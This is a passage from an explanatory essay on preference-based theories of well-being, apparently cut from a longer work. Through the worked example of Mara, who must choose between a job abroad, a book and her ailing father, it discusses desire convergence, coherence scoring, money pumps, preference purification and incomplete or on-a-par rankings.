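Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects both the claim that convergence is needed and the optimism that it will occur. He begins with tastes, which seem to differ even among well-informed people. Smith prefers beer to wine, and it would be odd if this showed that he or the wine drinkers were irrational. Smith answers by counting a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. Everyone can then agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. Sobel thinks this reply may well work.

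But it doesn't work for ideals, which a person wants to live up to even if she stops caring about them. Someone may want to dress fashionably only as long as she enjoys it, or she may want to be a fashionable person whatever she comes to enjoy. Sobel argues that rational people would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes, and would then have to share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody considers moral requirements. Other rational people needn't share Mara's independence if it is a taste, but if it is an ideal, then on Smith's view they must either share it or show that she would lose it on reflection.

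Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. He likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and he thinks this gives him a reason to choose chocolate whether or not all rational beings agree about anything. On Smith's view, if rational beings failed to converge, Sobel would have no reason even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He also thinks people can disagree about reasons without convergence. Two people can argue about what Mara has reason to do, and one of them can be wrong, even if the answer depends entirely on what Mara would want.

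Sobel points out that many historical moral arguments succeeded because they contained factual errors, relied on religious authority, came from persuasive people or addressed an audience that couldn't object. Most also took place among people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel doesn't think Smith has supplied any.

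Hubin adds that correct deliberation might make people disagree more. Two people who now differ slightly over how steeply taxes should rise with income might think carefully, correct all their mistakes, and end up with one a radical egalitarian and the other a defender of laissez-faire.

One defence of Smith, in *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), compares desires with beliefs about what is true a priori, meaning what reflection can establish without observation. The usual argument against expecting desires to converge is that where people end up depends on where they start, and the paper argues that this applies just as much to a priori beliefs. So anyone who expects ideal reasoners to agree in their a priori beliefs should expect them to agree in their desires as well. But we usually expect ideal mathematicians to agree because we think there is a truth for them to find. Smith can't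 explain agreement in desire that way, because he thinks the agreement is what makes a thing desirable.

### Why Smith gave up the argument

Thirty years after the book, Smith wrote in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that he had failed to show that ideal reasoners would converge. He illustrated the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent at their work, and each considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires, and Shcanlon with those of a contractualist, who thinks right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another.

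Smith can't determine whether either of them has reasoned badly by checking whose conclusions are true, because he needed the account of good reasoning to establish which conclusions are true. In 1994 he tried to exclude bad reasoners by excluding groupthink and intellectual arrogance. He now thinks he never defined either without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

His replacement starts from the idea of an agent, a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Agents can be better or worse at being agents, and an ideal one would reliably do what it has most reason to do. Other agents, or the same agent at another time, could prevent this by interfering with it or damaging its abilities. Smith concludes that every ideal agent must want all agents to have the abilities they need to act, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them. So ideal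 agents still converge, but only on these two desires.

This much more modest kind of convergence would help Mara less. Her father needs help, but so do many other people, and a nurse could provide much of what he needs. Smith holds that non-moral reasons depend on what the person happens to want, so the choice between the job and the book still depends on her conflicting desires. Even on the moral side, Smith (2025) acknowledges in *The Ethics of Agency* that his two principles need to be weighed against each other. Someone might also ask why Mara should want to be an ideal agent if her own desires give her no reason to.

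But a preference-based account of the good can survive without convergence. It allows different things to be good for different people, so what is good for Mara doesn't depend on whether Shinger would end up wanting the same things. It requires only that there be one best way to make her own attitudes coherent. Hubin doubts that people have a single best way, because several general desires can unify the same specific ones equally well, just as several theories can fit the same observations.

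Mara, for example, has specific desires to phone her father every evening, send him money and tell him about her work. A general desire to look after the people who depend on her would explain most of these, and so would a general desire to make him glad of what he gave up for her education. But the desire to look after him would favour staying near him, while the desire to make him glad could favour taking the job abroad.

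### Scoring Mara's attitudes for coherence

It is hard to tell how serious this problem is if "coherent" means only that attitudes fit together well. Smith gave no more exact definition, but Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) did in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*. They start with a set of elements, some joined by weighted positive or negative links. Maximizing coherence means choosing which elements to keep and which to drop so that the satisfied links have the greatest possible total weight. The textbook chapter *Coherence* allows the elements to include goals and plans as well as propositions, so the definition can cover Mara's values.

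Two rules determine the score:

- A positive link counts if Mara keeps both attitudes or drops both.
- A negative link counts if she keeps exactly one of the two.

Setting the book aside, suppose Mara has four attitudes. She thinks that success matters (W), that going abroad is good (G), that what she owes her father matters (D), and that caring for him in person is good (C). Caring about success supports going abroad, so W and G have a positive link of 3. What she owes her father supports caring for him in person, so D and C have a positive link of 3. W and D have a positive link of 2, perhaps because her father worked hard so that she could succeed. G and C have a negative link of 4 because she can't be in both places.

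If she keeps W and G and drops D and C, she satisfies the link between W and G (3), the link between D and C because she has dropped both (3), and the negative link because she has kept only G from that pair (4). She fails only the link between W and D, so she scores 10 out of a possible 12.

If she keeps W, D and G, she satisfies the link between success and what she owes her father, but loses the link between D and C. The total is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, the same as for keeping W, D and C. The table shows all sixteen possible sets, each next to its exact opposite.

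| Attitudes kept | Exact opposite | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| W, G | D, C | 10 |
| W, D, G | C | 9 |
| W, D, C | G | 9 |
| All four | None | 8 |
| W, C | D, G | 4 |
| W | D, G, C | 3 |
| D | W, G, C | 3 |
| W, D | G, C | 2 |

Two sets share the top score. In one, Mara cares about success and going abroad, but not about what she owes her father or about caring for him. In the other, she cares only about her father. These sets closely match the two lives she was torn between at the start.

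The tie does not depend on the numbers. Whether a link counts depends only on whether Mara treats its two attitudes the same way or differently. If she drops everything she had kept and keeps everything she had dropped, this doesn't change for any pair of attitudes, so the same links count and the score can't change. For example, raising the link between success and going abroad from 3 to 5 raises both of the top scores to 12, so it doesn't help the case for the job.

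Another consequence is that caring about nothing scores 8, the same as keeping all four attitudes. The Klansman's two ways of becoming consistent tie for the same reason. A positive link requires only that he treat white and black people's welfare alike, so he can satisfy it by caring about everyone or no one.

To break these ties, we must give some attitude weight apart from its links. If keeping D earns Mara 1 extra point, the set with D and C wins with 11. If keeping W earns the point instead, the set with W and G wins. If W and D each earn 2 extra points, she does best to keep both, but she scores 13 whether she adds G or C. She can then hold on to both success and what she owes her father, but she still has to decide whether to get on the plane. One might give extra weight to the attitudes that make her who she is, but coherence doesn't determine which those are.

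Something must also determine how strong the links are. If Mara came to see her success mainly as a way of repaying her father, the link between W and D might rise from 2 to 4, and keeping both would then be most coherent. The students who considered job offers changed their ratings to suit the job they favoured, so Mara's sense of how strongly her attitudes support one another may also shift with her decision.

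### Whether coherence should outweigh something a person cherishes

Suppose a little extra weight on success breaks the tie, and the most coherent set for Mara contains only W and G. She then has to go abroad and also stop thinking that she owes her father anything that matters. If she went abroad but still thought so, her set would satisfy 1 point less of her links. It isn't obvious why she should give up an attitude she may have had all her life for a difference of 1 point.

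People have an obvious reason to make their *beliefs* coherent. Giovanni's three moral intuitions can't all be right, so if he keeps them all, he must be wrong about something. But "going abroad is good" and "caring for him in person is good" can both be true, even though Mara can't act on both. If she chooses one and goes on valuing the other, she will feel some regret, but she won't have contradicted herself.

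Defenders of coherence might point to science, where people prefer simple and unified theories. *On the limits of idealized values* considers the suggestion that we should reason about values in the way that works best for questions with right answers. If simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, perhaps it is a virtue in ethics too. Carlsmith asks why it should be. On an idealizing view, there is no independent truth about values that simpler values would be more likely to match.

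Smith's narrower reply is that people feel pressure to make their moral principles more general and unified, and that the desires that go with those principles should respond to the same pressure. He writes that Derek Parfit's criticisms show at best that not *all* basic desires are subject to it. Smith's reply may be enough to criticize someone who cares about suffering only on weekdays. But Mara's love for her father isn't a principle, and few people would think less of it because she doesn't love other sick old men.

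In a 1996 review of one of Smith's papers, Lee Overton asks why he should care about unifying all his desires, when deliberation might reasonably leave some of his arbitrary ones alone.

### What the money pump proves

Defenders of coherence can also appeal to the money pump. Francene's swaps leave her with the holiday she started with and less money, which she herself thinks is worse. Her preferences therefore lead her to do badly by her own standards, which seems a good reason for her to make them coherent. But the argument is weaker than it looks, even setting aside that nobody can trade a dying father back and forth.

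One weakness is that a person with circular preferences may foresee the later offers. Suppose Mara has the job, and a dealer plans to offer her three swaps for a small fee each: the job for staying with her father, then staying for the book, then the book for the job. If she refuses a swap, he leaves. Mara can work backwards from the last offer. Once she had the book, she would pay to swap it for the job, so accepting the second swap would mean ending up with the job. She prefers staying to the job, so she would refuse the second swap. She therefore pays for the first swap and stops there. Her preferences are still circular, but she has paid only one fee, and for something she prefers to what she had.

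Foresight protects her only if refusing makes the dealer go away. Suppose he comes back for three rounds whatever she does, and each time offers the option she prefers to the one she has. In the last round, she will accept. Knowing this in the second round, she sees that accepting will leave her one step further around the circle than refusing would, and she prefers the option one step further on. The same is true in the first round. So she accepts all three swaps, even though she foresees that she will end up with the job and have paid three fees.

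A more important limit is that the money pump works only against someone whose preferences are circular. It doesn't show that anyone should unify her desires in Smith's sense. A person who wants strawberries but not blackberries can have a consistent ranking of fruit, and no dealer can exploit her. Mara could also rank going abroad first, then the book, then staying, and still think she owes her father a great deal. The pump wouldn't work against her, although this isn't her most coherent set of attitudes.

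The pump also relies on the person's desire not to waste money, so the strength of the reason it gives her depends on how much she stands to lose. Francene loses a few fees and can avoid this by changing her mind about Los Angeles, which is probably a small sacrifice for her. If Mara could avoid losing a few fees only by ceasing to care about her father, paying them might be quite reasonable.

Carlsmith raises the same issue about coherence in general. A person may want her values to be consistent and coherent, but she also wants many other things, and coherence would require giving some of them up. He asks why coherence should be a hard constraint that can eliminate other values, rather than one value among many. He thinks more can be said for giving coherence a special place, but he doesn't make that case.

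Avoiding cycles seems to deserve a special place, since a person whose preferences go in a circle gets no guidance from them about which option to take. Treating the rest of the coherence Smith wanted as one value among many seems closer to how people live. Someone can take a job abroad and think for years that she owes her parents more than she gives them. She might be more coherent if she stopped thinking this, but she might also think less of herself. However, if coherence is only one of Mara's values, she has to decide how much it matters compared with love, ambition and independence, and she already had no way of weighing those three against one another.

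## Recovering one ordering from inconsistent choices

Even if Mara can't say how much her love weighs against her ambition, we may be able to infer it from her choices. Behavioural welfare economists rely on this idea when they treat a person's inconsistent choices as errors around one underlying ranking, estimate that ranking, and take her welfare to consist in satisfying it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this approach preference purification, a phrase they borrow from Daniel Hausman.

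Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the approach famous with their book *Nudge*. In one of their main examples, a cafeteria manager knows that customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter, and she has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein think she should try to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. But the customers' choices change with the display, so Thaler and Sunstein rely on the judgement customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

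Full-information theorists say something similar, but the manager needs an answer she can act on, so economists have tried to calculate one. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past survey answers about risky treatments conflict. The doctor uses the answers to fit a model in which people give extra weight to losses and treat probabilities unevenly. She then removes those two tendencies from the model and picks the treatment that ranks highest without them.

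### The ranking that fits best

The doctor's method requires a theory of which biases people have. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use only the choices themselves. They compare every possible ranking of the options with everything the person chose. Each time she passes over an option that a ranking places above the one she took, that ranking needs one swap, because the two options would have to change places for the ranking to explain her choice. The swaps index is the average number of swaps per choice for the ranking that needs the fewest:

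swaps index = minimum over all rankings of Σ (share of choices in which she faced menu M and took x) × (number of options in M ranked above x)

The ranking that achieves this minimum is called the swaps preference, and Apesteguia and Ballester propose it as a ranking of what is better and worse for her.

Suppose Mara chooses between each pair of her options once a day for ten days. She picks the job (A) over the book (B) 8 times, the book over staying near her father (S) 7 times, and staying over the job 6 times. Her majority choices form the same cycle as before. Because each menu has only two options, each choice that contradicts the ranking counts as one swap.

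| Ranking | Contradictions, A or B | Contradictions, B or S | Contradictions, S or A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, S | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| S, A, B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| B, S, A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| A, S, B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| B, A, S | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| S, B, A | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The best fit is A, B, S, so on this method the job is best for her. The index is 11/30, or about 0.37.

When three options form a cycle, the method amounts to reversing the preference with the smallest majority, which for Mara is her preference for staying over the job. The demand for consistency alone didn't determine which preference to reverse. The method also seems fair to her, since nobody had to give one of her sentiments priority over the others.

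The ranking A, B, S doesn't fit Mara's choices very well, though. It agrees with 19 of the 30, and any ranking would agree with 15 if she had split every pair five to five. Apesteguia and Ballester say that a high index calls for more caution about what is truly good for the person. Many people are much more consistent than Mara when the choices are simpler. Apesteguia and Ballester applied the index to an earlier experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose between bundles of two goods, and 70 of them were perfectly consistent.

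Mara's result is also fragile. If she had reversed one choice of the job over staying and one of the book over staying, S, A, B would have won with 11 contradictions to 13 for A, B, S. A single choice of S from a menu of all three options would add two swaps to the count for A, B, S, which ranks both other options above S, and so tie it with S, A, B at 13.

If every majority had been 7 to 3, three rankings would have tied at 13: A, B, S; S, A, B; and B, S, A. These are the rankings that ambition, love and independence gave Mara at the start. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost all sets of choice frequencies have a unique best ranking. Exact ties should therefore be rare in large bodies of data, but in a choice like Mara's, a narrow win is hardly more reassuring than a tie.

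### Why Mara wavers

The ranking that best fits a person's choices may not be her true ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the two match if, for every pair of options, she chooses the truly better one more often than the worse one. They show that several common models of error meet this condition. In one, a random error affects how good each option seems at the moment of choice. In another, the person usually takes the best option but sometimes overlooks it. In a third, choosing carefully takes effort, so she accepts some mistakes.

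Mara's choices don't meet the condition for any ranking, because the majorities go in a circle. If A, B, S were her true ranking, she should have picked the job over staying more often than not, but she picked it only 4 times in 10. So we can't use the theorem to conclude that she really prefers the job.

A defender might attribute the cycle to luck, since ten choices are not many. If Mara truly prefers the job to staying but picks it only 60% of the time, staying would win at least six of ten comparisons about one time in six. Asking her more often would help settle this, because luck could not plausibly explain a cycle that persisted over thousands of choices.

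But luck is a poor explanation if her errors follow the logit model, a widely used model of random error. In that model, multiplying the odds of choosing A over B by the odds of choosing B over C gives the odds of choosing A over C. Mara chose the job over the book at odds of 4 to 1 and the book over staying at odds of 7 to 3. If those are her true odds, she should choose the job over staying at odds of 28 to 3, or about nine times in ten.

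Her totals could also arise with very little error. Suppose she answered from ambition on four of the ten days, from love on three and from independence on two, and her answers went in a circle on the remaining day. This would produce exactly the 8, 7 and 6 she recorded. The index would then select ambition's ranking because she answered from ambition on more days than from love or independence. The three-way tie at 7 to 3 would arise if she answered from each sentiment on three days and her answers again went in a circle on the tenth.

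How often a sentiment dominates seems a poor guide to how much it should count. Mara might think about her father mainly on days when he phones, and it would be strange if the job became better for her because he lost his voice and couldn't phone for a week. An economist who treats her less frequent answers as errors assumes that she wavers because something interferes with her judgement. If she wavers because she cares about several things, her less frequent answers express her values as much as the others do.

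The result can also depend on how often someone asks her each question. Suppose an interviewer asks Mara about staying and the job thirty times instead of ten, and she still picks staying 60% of the time. The ordering A, B, S now has 23 contradictions and S, A, B has 21, so staying comes out best, although the proportions of her answers haven't changed. Apesteguia and Ballester offer a version of the index that weights pairs differently, which could correct for this, but the economist then has to decide how much each comparison matters.

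More data won't remove errors that mostly run in one direction. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Someone who behaved like both groups would refuse $5 for the mug when selling it, but would take $5 over the mug when choosing between them. The swaps preference would then rank the mug above or below $5 depending on which question the experimenter asked more often.

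Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that their method can fail for people who don't consider every option, since such people may seldom choose what they would like best. Lu and Netzer extended the index to ordinary consumer choice, where the number of possible purchases is infinite. They similarly found that the index recovers the true preference if a suitable version of the condition holds, but that some models of interest violate it.

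### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object, more basically, that there may be no true ranking to recover. They argue that purifiers treat a person as if a rational agent were trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has a ranking that doesn't change with context, and the shell distorts it through lapses of attention, limited intelligence and weakness of will. Economists don't literally believe in such an agent, but removing the interference won't reveal a stable ranking unless people can form one when nothing interferes.

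Psychologists can explain the cafeteria customers' choices without assuming this capacity. When the cake is at the front, customers pay more attention to it and so give more weight to the pleasure of eating it. Calling one way of distributing attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to this explanation. Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later and mostly helps automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty, so they see no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking to produce a complete ranking on its own.

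They also ask what would happen if the interference were gone. Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is there. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control. He knows how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would improve his health. If these facts and his feelings don't settle which is better, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. He could adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but he would be making it up, and it is hard to see why we should say Joe had it all along.

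The same could happen to a SuperMara, who would be as torn as the fully informed Mara was.

When two of Leonard Savage's choices among the Allais gambles conflicted, he decided which to change by considering a third choice, between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money and brought his other choices into line. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it led him to the uniquely correct answer. Although his revision resembles a successful purification, he had added another inclination and trusted it more than the others.

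Infante and colleagues still accept that people can make mistakes about their own preferences, and that someone who overpays for electricity because the tariffs are confusing has probably made one. They also don't object if an economist tidies up inconsistent choices to fit a model, provided she doesn't claim to have found the person's real preferences. Apesteguia and Ballester's method is useful for that, and they sometimes describe the swaps preference as the best approximation to a person's choices. But a preference-based account of the good needs more than an approximation. If the job is good for Mara only because A, B, S summarizes her answers a little better than the alternatives, it is unclear why she should care.

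### Hausman's reply and later change of mind

Hausman replies that we can often tell what someone really prefers without imagining an inner agent. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports his version of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman concludes that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so he really prefers the fruit. Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias.

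Preference reversals are a problem for the suggestion about experiments, because neither choosing between two bets nor pricing them is obviously the biased way to reveal a preference. The point about regret is more persuasive, because people do treat regret as a sign that they have made a mistake. But Infante and colleagues describe a version of Joe who values health, small pleasures, resolve and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret not bringing enough money to buy it. Asking him which of these moments shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

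Mara could also regret either choice. On her father's hospital ward she might be ashamed of having considered the job, and at a friend's promotion party she might be ashamed of having hesitated. Her regrets would be evidence that she cares about both her father and her career, which she already knew.

Another defense of purification drops the idea of an inner process. It defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met certain requirements, such as containing no cycles, whether or not anything in her psychology could produce them. This avoids the objection that psychologists have found no inner rational agent, but a requirement against cycles still leaves Mara with three rankings to choose from.

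The criticism gained ground over the next few years. Thoma (2020) called it powerful, and Hausman conceded much of it in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (published online in 2022 and in print in 2025). He still thinks we can purify preferences that rest on false beliefs, such as Gertrude's wish in *Hamlet* to drink wine she doesn't know is poisoned. But his friend Mary knows what she is doing when she takes a second helping of chocolate mousse, and she regrets it the next morning. Mary may believe that her real self is the one who refuses dessert, but she may instead be a lover of food who is still influenced by a strict upbringing. Hausman now says that economists who purify preferences like hers are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists".

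He still defends many nudges, but he does so using rules of thumb about what is prudent for most people. Enrolling employees in a retirement plan unless they opt out is a good idea because saving for old age is usually wise, even if many of them had no settled preference about it. This approach seems sensible for pensions and cafeterias, but it is less useful to Mara because there is no comparably reliable rule about whether to leave an ill father for a good job.

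The change does little damage to Hausman's view, because he never thought that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. He thinks preferences are at best evidence of what is good for a person, and he can look for other evidence when they are unreliable. Someone who holds a preference-based account can't do this so easily. If Mary had no ordering to purify, on such an account there may be no fact about whether the mousse was good for her.

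### Valuing opportunities instead of preferences

Sugden draws a different conclusion, which is that economists should stop looking for the ranking. According to his opportunity criterion, as *Taking psychology seriously* explains it, it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity rather than less, whether or not her decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. (Bernheim and Rangel, by contrast, still rank options by a person's choices, but only where those choices don't conflict.)

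The criterion implies that Mara would lose something if a publisher withdrew its interest and she could no longer write the book, even if she would never have chosen to write it. It also implies that she would gain something if she had the option of moving into her father's house. Neither judgment requires knowing how she ranks these options. This is an advantage over adding up her rescaled desires, where introducing the house as a fourth option changed which of the other three was best for her.

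The criterion is harder to apply when she gains one option and loses another. A choice between the job and the book does not clearly give her more or less opportunity than a choice between the book and staying. Comparing them requires knowing how much each option matters, and the natural way to find out is to ask what she wants.

People also sometimes want fewer options. Mara might be relieved if the employer withdrew the offer, because she could then stay with her father without wondering whether she was wasting her talent. A preference-based account can count her relief as a benefit, while the opportunity criterion counts only the loss of an option.

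Sugden can reply that he is addressing citizens who are considering what rules they could all agree to live under, not advising Mara or a benevolent planner who wants to improve her life. These citizens may know that their choices will change with mood and context and still want the freedom to make them. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his proposal a step in the right direction but says it doesn't draw enough on psychology. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden stands by his criticism of the inner rational agent. He also maintains that, within an approach based on agreement, opportunity comes before welfare and particular parts of it, such as health or a sense of agency.

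The opportunity criterion therefore doesn't seem to be a preference-based account of the good, because it makes the chance to write the book valuable for Mara without appealing to any desire to write it. *Preferences versus opportunities* describes Sugden's approach as valuing opportunities whether or not a person's choices reveal consistent and stable preferences. That alone would not rule out a preference-based account, since an actual-desire theory need not require consistency either.

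Basing Sugden's criterion on a preference would introduce exceptions that the criterion doesn't have. Perhaps nearly everyone wants to be able to get whatever she later comes to want, and opportunity is good for her because it satisfies this desire. An account based on this single preference would make opportunity good only for people who have it, and only as far as it outweighs their other desires, such as Mara's wish that the employer would withdraw the offer.

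Sugden keeps part of the appeal of preference-based accounts by not letting an expert overrule what people choose. To do this, he gives up on answering Mara's question. Someone who follows his criterion can try to keep the offer open for her, but the criterion doesn't imply that accepting it would be good for her or that refusing it would be.

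## Accepting that some options cannot be ranked

Sugden gives up looking for Mara's ranking. A less drastic reply is to keep whatever part of a ranking her attitudes support and accept that the rest is missing. On this view, there may be no fact about whether the job abroad is better for her than staying near her father, but there are still many facts about what is good for her. This reply rejects premise 2 of the challenge, which requires a person's attitudes to rank some option highest.

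### Better on every acceptable resolution

Suppose there are several acceptable ways of resolving the conflicts among Mara's sentiments, and each yields a ranking of her options. Let K be the set of these rankings. The intersection rule then defines what is better for her:

x is better than y if and only if x ranks above y in every ranking in K

The intersection rule ranks one option above another only when all the rankings agree. Amartya Sen used a rule of this form in 1973 to compare distributions of income when the standards for judging inequality conflict. Isaac Levi developed a related rule for individual decisions in *Hard Choices* (1986). He held that someone whose values conflict may choose any option that comes first in at least one permissible ranking, and he counted weighted mixtures of permissible rankings as permissible too. The two rules can differ on a compromise that comes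 second in every sentiment's ranking. If no other option beats it in all of them, the intersection rule allows it, but Levi's rule excludes it unless it comes first in some mixture.

If K contains only the rankings that ambition, love and independence gave Mara, her three options are unranked against each other, because her sentiments disagree about every pair. She could also keep her present job (J), which she dislikes and which leaves her little time for her father. All three sentiments rank J last, so the job abroad (A), the book (B) and staying near her father (S) are each better for her than J, but A, B and S are still unranked against each other.

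This ordering can't contain a cycle, because if x is above y in every ranking and y is above z in every ranking, then x is above z in every ranking too. The rule also meets all four of Steedman and Krause's conditions, which is possible because it doesn't have to rank every pair of options. For example, adding J makes no difference to how A, B and S compare, whereas a fourth option changed the winner when Mara added up rescaled scores. The drawback is that a single opposing sentiment is enough to prevent a ranking. If ninety-nine of Mara's sentiments favoured the job over the book and one favoured the book, the pair would be unranked.

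### Equally good, on a par or incomparable

Two options can lack a ranking for different reasons. *Values Compared* (Rabinowicz 2009) distinguishes these using K, the set of preference orderings that a person may rationally have, and allows the orderings themselves to contain gaps. Someone who is indifferent between two options is equally ready to take either, while someone with a gap sees reasons on both sides and can't balance them. She may still choose if she has to, but choosing doesn't resolve the conflict.

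| Relation between x and y | Condition on K |
|---|---|
| x is better | Every ordering puts x above y |
| Equally good | Every ordering is indifferent between them |
| On a par | One ordering puts x above y and another puts y above x |
| Incomparable | Every ordering has a gap between them |
| Weakly incomparable | At least one ordering has a gap between them |

By these definitions, taking the job and staying near her father are on a par for Mara. The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced parity by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the better artist. If they were equally good, a slightly improved Mozart, who wrote a few more operas, would have to be better than Michelangelo, and he doesn't seem to be. The same test applies if Mara's employer raises the salary by 1%, turning the original offer, A, into A+. Every resolution ranks A+ above A, but love still ranks staying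 above both. So the raise doesn't make the job better for her than staying, which means the two original options weren't equally good.

Joshua Gert, who first explained parity in terms of what a person may prefer, gave each option its own range of permissible strengths of preference. Rabinowicz shows that this fails because it permits preferring the worse of two artists. If one may value Mozart anywhere from 10 to 30 and the improved Mozart anywhere from 11 to 31, then one may value Mozart at 25 and the improved Mozart at 15. Using whole preference orderings avoids this, because the improved Mozart can rank above Mozart in every permissible ordering, however high or low both are placed.

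Parity may not be a separate relation. Perhaps the job is better for Mara, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Rabinowicz leaves this open and claims only that parity is possible. The difference is probably small for Mara, since on either view she would not uncover a hidden ranking by reflecting longer.

Examples of incomparability are harder to find. A person and an event are incomparable because it makes no sense to prefer one to the other, but Rabinowicz is unsure whether two options of the same kind are ever incomparable. His most promising case is a mother who has to choose which of her children to save. Perhaps it would be just as wrong for Mara to weigh her father against a salary as for the mother to rank her children. If so, neither the ranking based on ambition nor the one based on love would belong in K.

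### Starting from inconsistent choices

An economist who knows nothing about Mara's sentiments can apply a similar rule to her choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define x as unambiguously chosen over y if a person never chooses y when x is available. They use this relation to judge what is better for the person, without claiming that a true ranking lies behind the choices.

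Over her ten days of answers, Mara chose each of A, B and S over each of the others at least twice, so this relation doesn't rank any of them above another. If she always turned down J, it ranks all three above J. The swaps index produced a complete ranking from the same answers.

Unambiguous choices can't form a cycle, provided we know what the person would choose from every menu. Suppose Mara unambiguously chose A over B, B over S, and S over A. Then she could not choose any of them from a menu of all three, but she has to choose something.

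The choice from the full menu therefore determines which option is unbeaten. Suppose Mara's choices between pairs always follow her usual cycle, and she takes the job, A, when all three options are available. She then unambiguously chooses A over B and B over S. But A and S are unranked, because she takes S when only those two are available and A when she could also write the book. The job is then the only unbeaten option. If she had taken S from the full menu, S would have been the only unbeaten option.

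Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that if a person chooses something from a menu, nothing else on that menu is better for her by their standard. This should reassure anyone who worries about experts overruling people, but it doesn't help Mara, who wants to know what to choose from the full menu before she chooses.

In some cases, Bernheim and Rangel's relation is the same as the intersection rule. Suppose Mara's choices depend on who last phoned her, but after any given call she ranks her options consistently. If we know what she would choose from every menu after every call, she unambiguously chooses x over y exactly when she would rank x above y after every call. Bernheim and Rangel apply this reasoning to the arbitrary numbers in Ariely and colleagues' pricing experiments, where each number has its own ranking.

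Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from choices between pairs only. He keeps a person's preference for x over y if no third option conflicts with it. More exactly, two conditions must hold for every option z, where "weakly prefers" means that she prefers something or is indifferent:

- If she weakly prefers z to x, she also weakly prefers z to y.
- If she weakly prefers y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z.

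Mara's majority preference for the job over the book fails the first condition, because she prefers staying to the job but not to the book. The other two preferences in her cycle fail in the same way, while her preferences for A, B and S over J all pass. Nishimura proves that only his method satisfies a set of six requirements, including that it never infers a preference that the person's choices don't show and that it keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle.

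The method works less well when people waver. If someone sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, Nishimura counts her as indifferent between them. Suppose Mara wavers between staying (S) and the job (A), and also between staying and the job with the 1% raise (A+), but always prefers to have the raise. She will accept S in place of A+, but not A. The transitive core therefore ranks A+ above S and S above A, so a 1% raise is enough to make the job better for her than staying with her father.

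This inference makes sense for people who can't detect small differences, and Nishimura shows that his method recovers their true ranking if their options vary widely enough. But Mara can see the difference between the two salaries. She wavers because she cares about both her career and her father.

*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a person's preferences with two relations instead of one. The first covers only the comparisons she finds easy, and it contains no cycles but may be incomplete. The second covers every choice she makes between two options, and it may contain cycles. This fits Mara quite well, since she finds it obvious that J is worst, and her choices form a cycle only when someone makes her choose among the rest.

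### How much guidance is left

Incomplete relations can be fairly informative in practice. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) applied two of them, unambiguous choice and the transitive core, to 102 students' choices between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. Just over half of the students and all of the households had made inconsistent choices. Among these people, unambiguous choice left an average of only 1.3 options per menu with nothing ranked above them in both data sets. The transitive core left 1.4 for the students and 1.6 for the households.

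These figures are encouraging, but payment plans and groceries are not much like Mara's options. The position of the gaps in a ranking also matters. Bouacida and Martin imagine one consumer who has a clear favourite and wavers between the two options below it, and another who wavers between the top two and ranks the third last. Their rankings are equally incomplete, but only the first consumer has a single best option. Mara is more like the second, since all her gaps are at the top.

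An incomplete ranking can still help her if she looks for new options. Suppose the employer would let her do a smaller version of the job from her father's town, on her own schedule, and this scores 5 on ambition, 7 on love and 5 on independence. It scores higher on all three sentiments than either the book or staying, so she can rule those out. She would then only have to compare it with the job abroad, which still scores higher on ambition.

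### Choosing among unranked options

Rabinowicz points out that someone with gaps in her preferences may make a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. Suppose Mara holds A+. She doesn't rank it above staying, so she might swap it for S. She doesn't rank S above A either, so she might then swap S for A. She now has the job she started with, at a lower salary. This is less serious than a money pump against cyclic preferences, because her preferences allow each swap without giving her a reason to make it.

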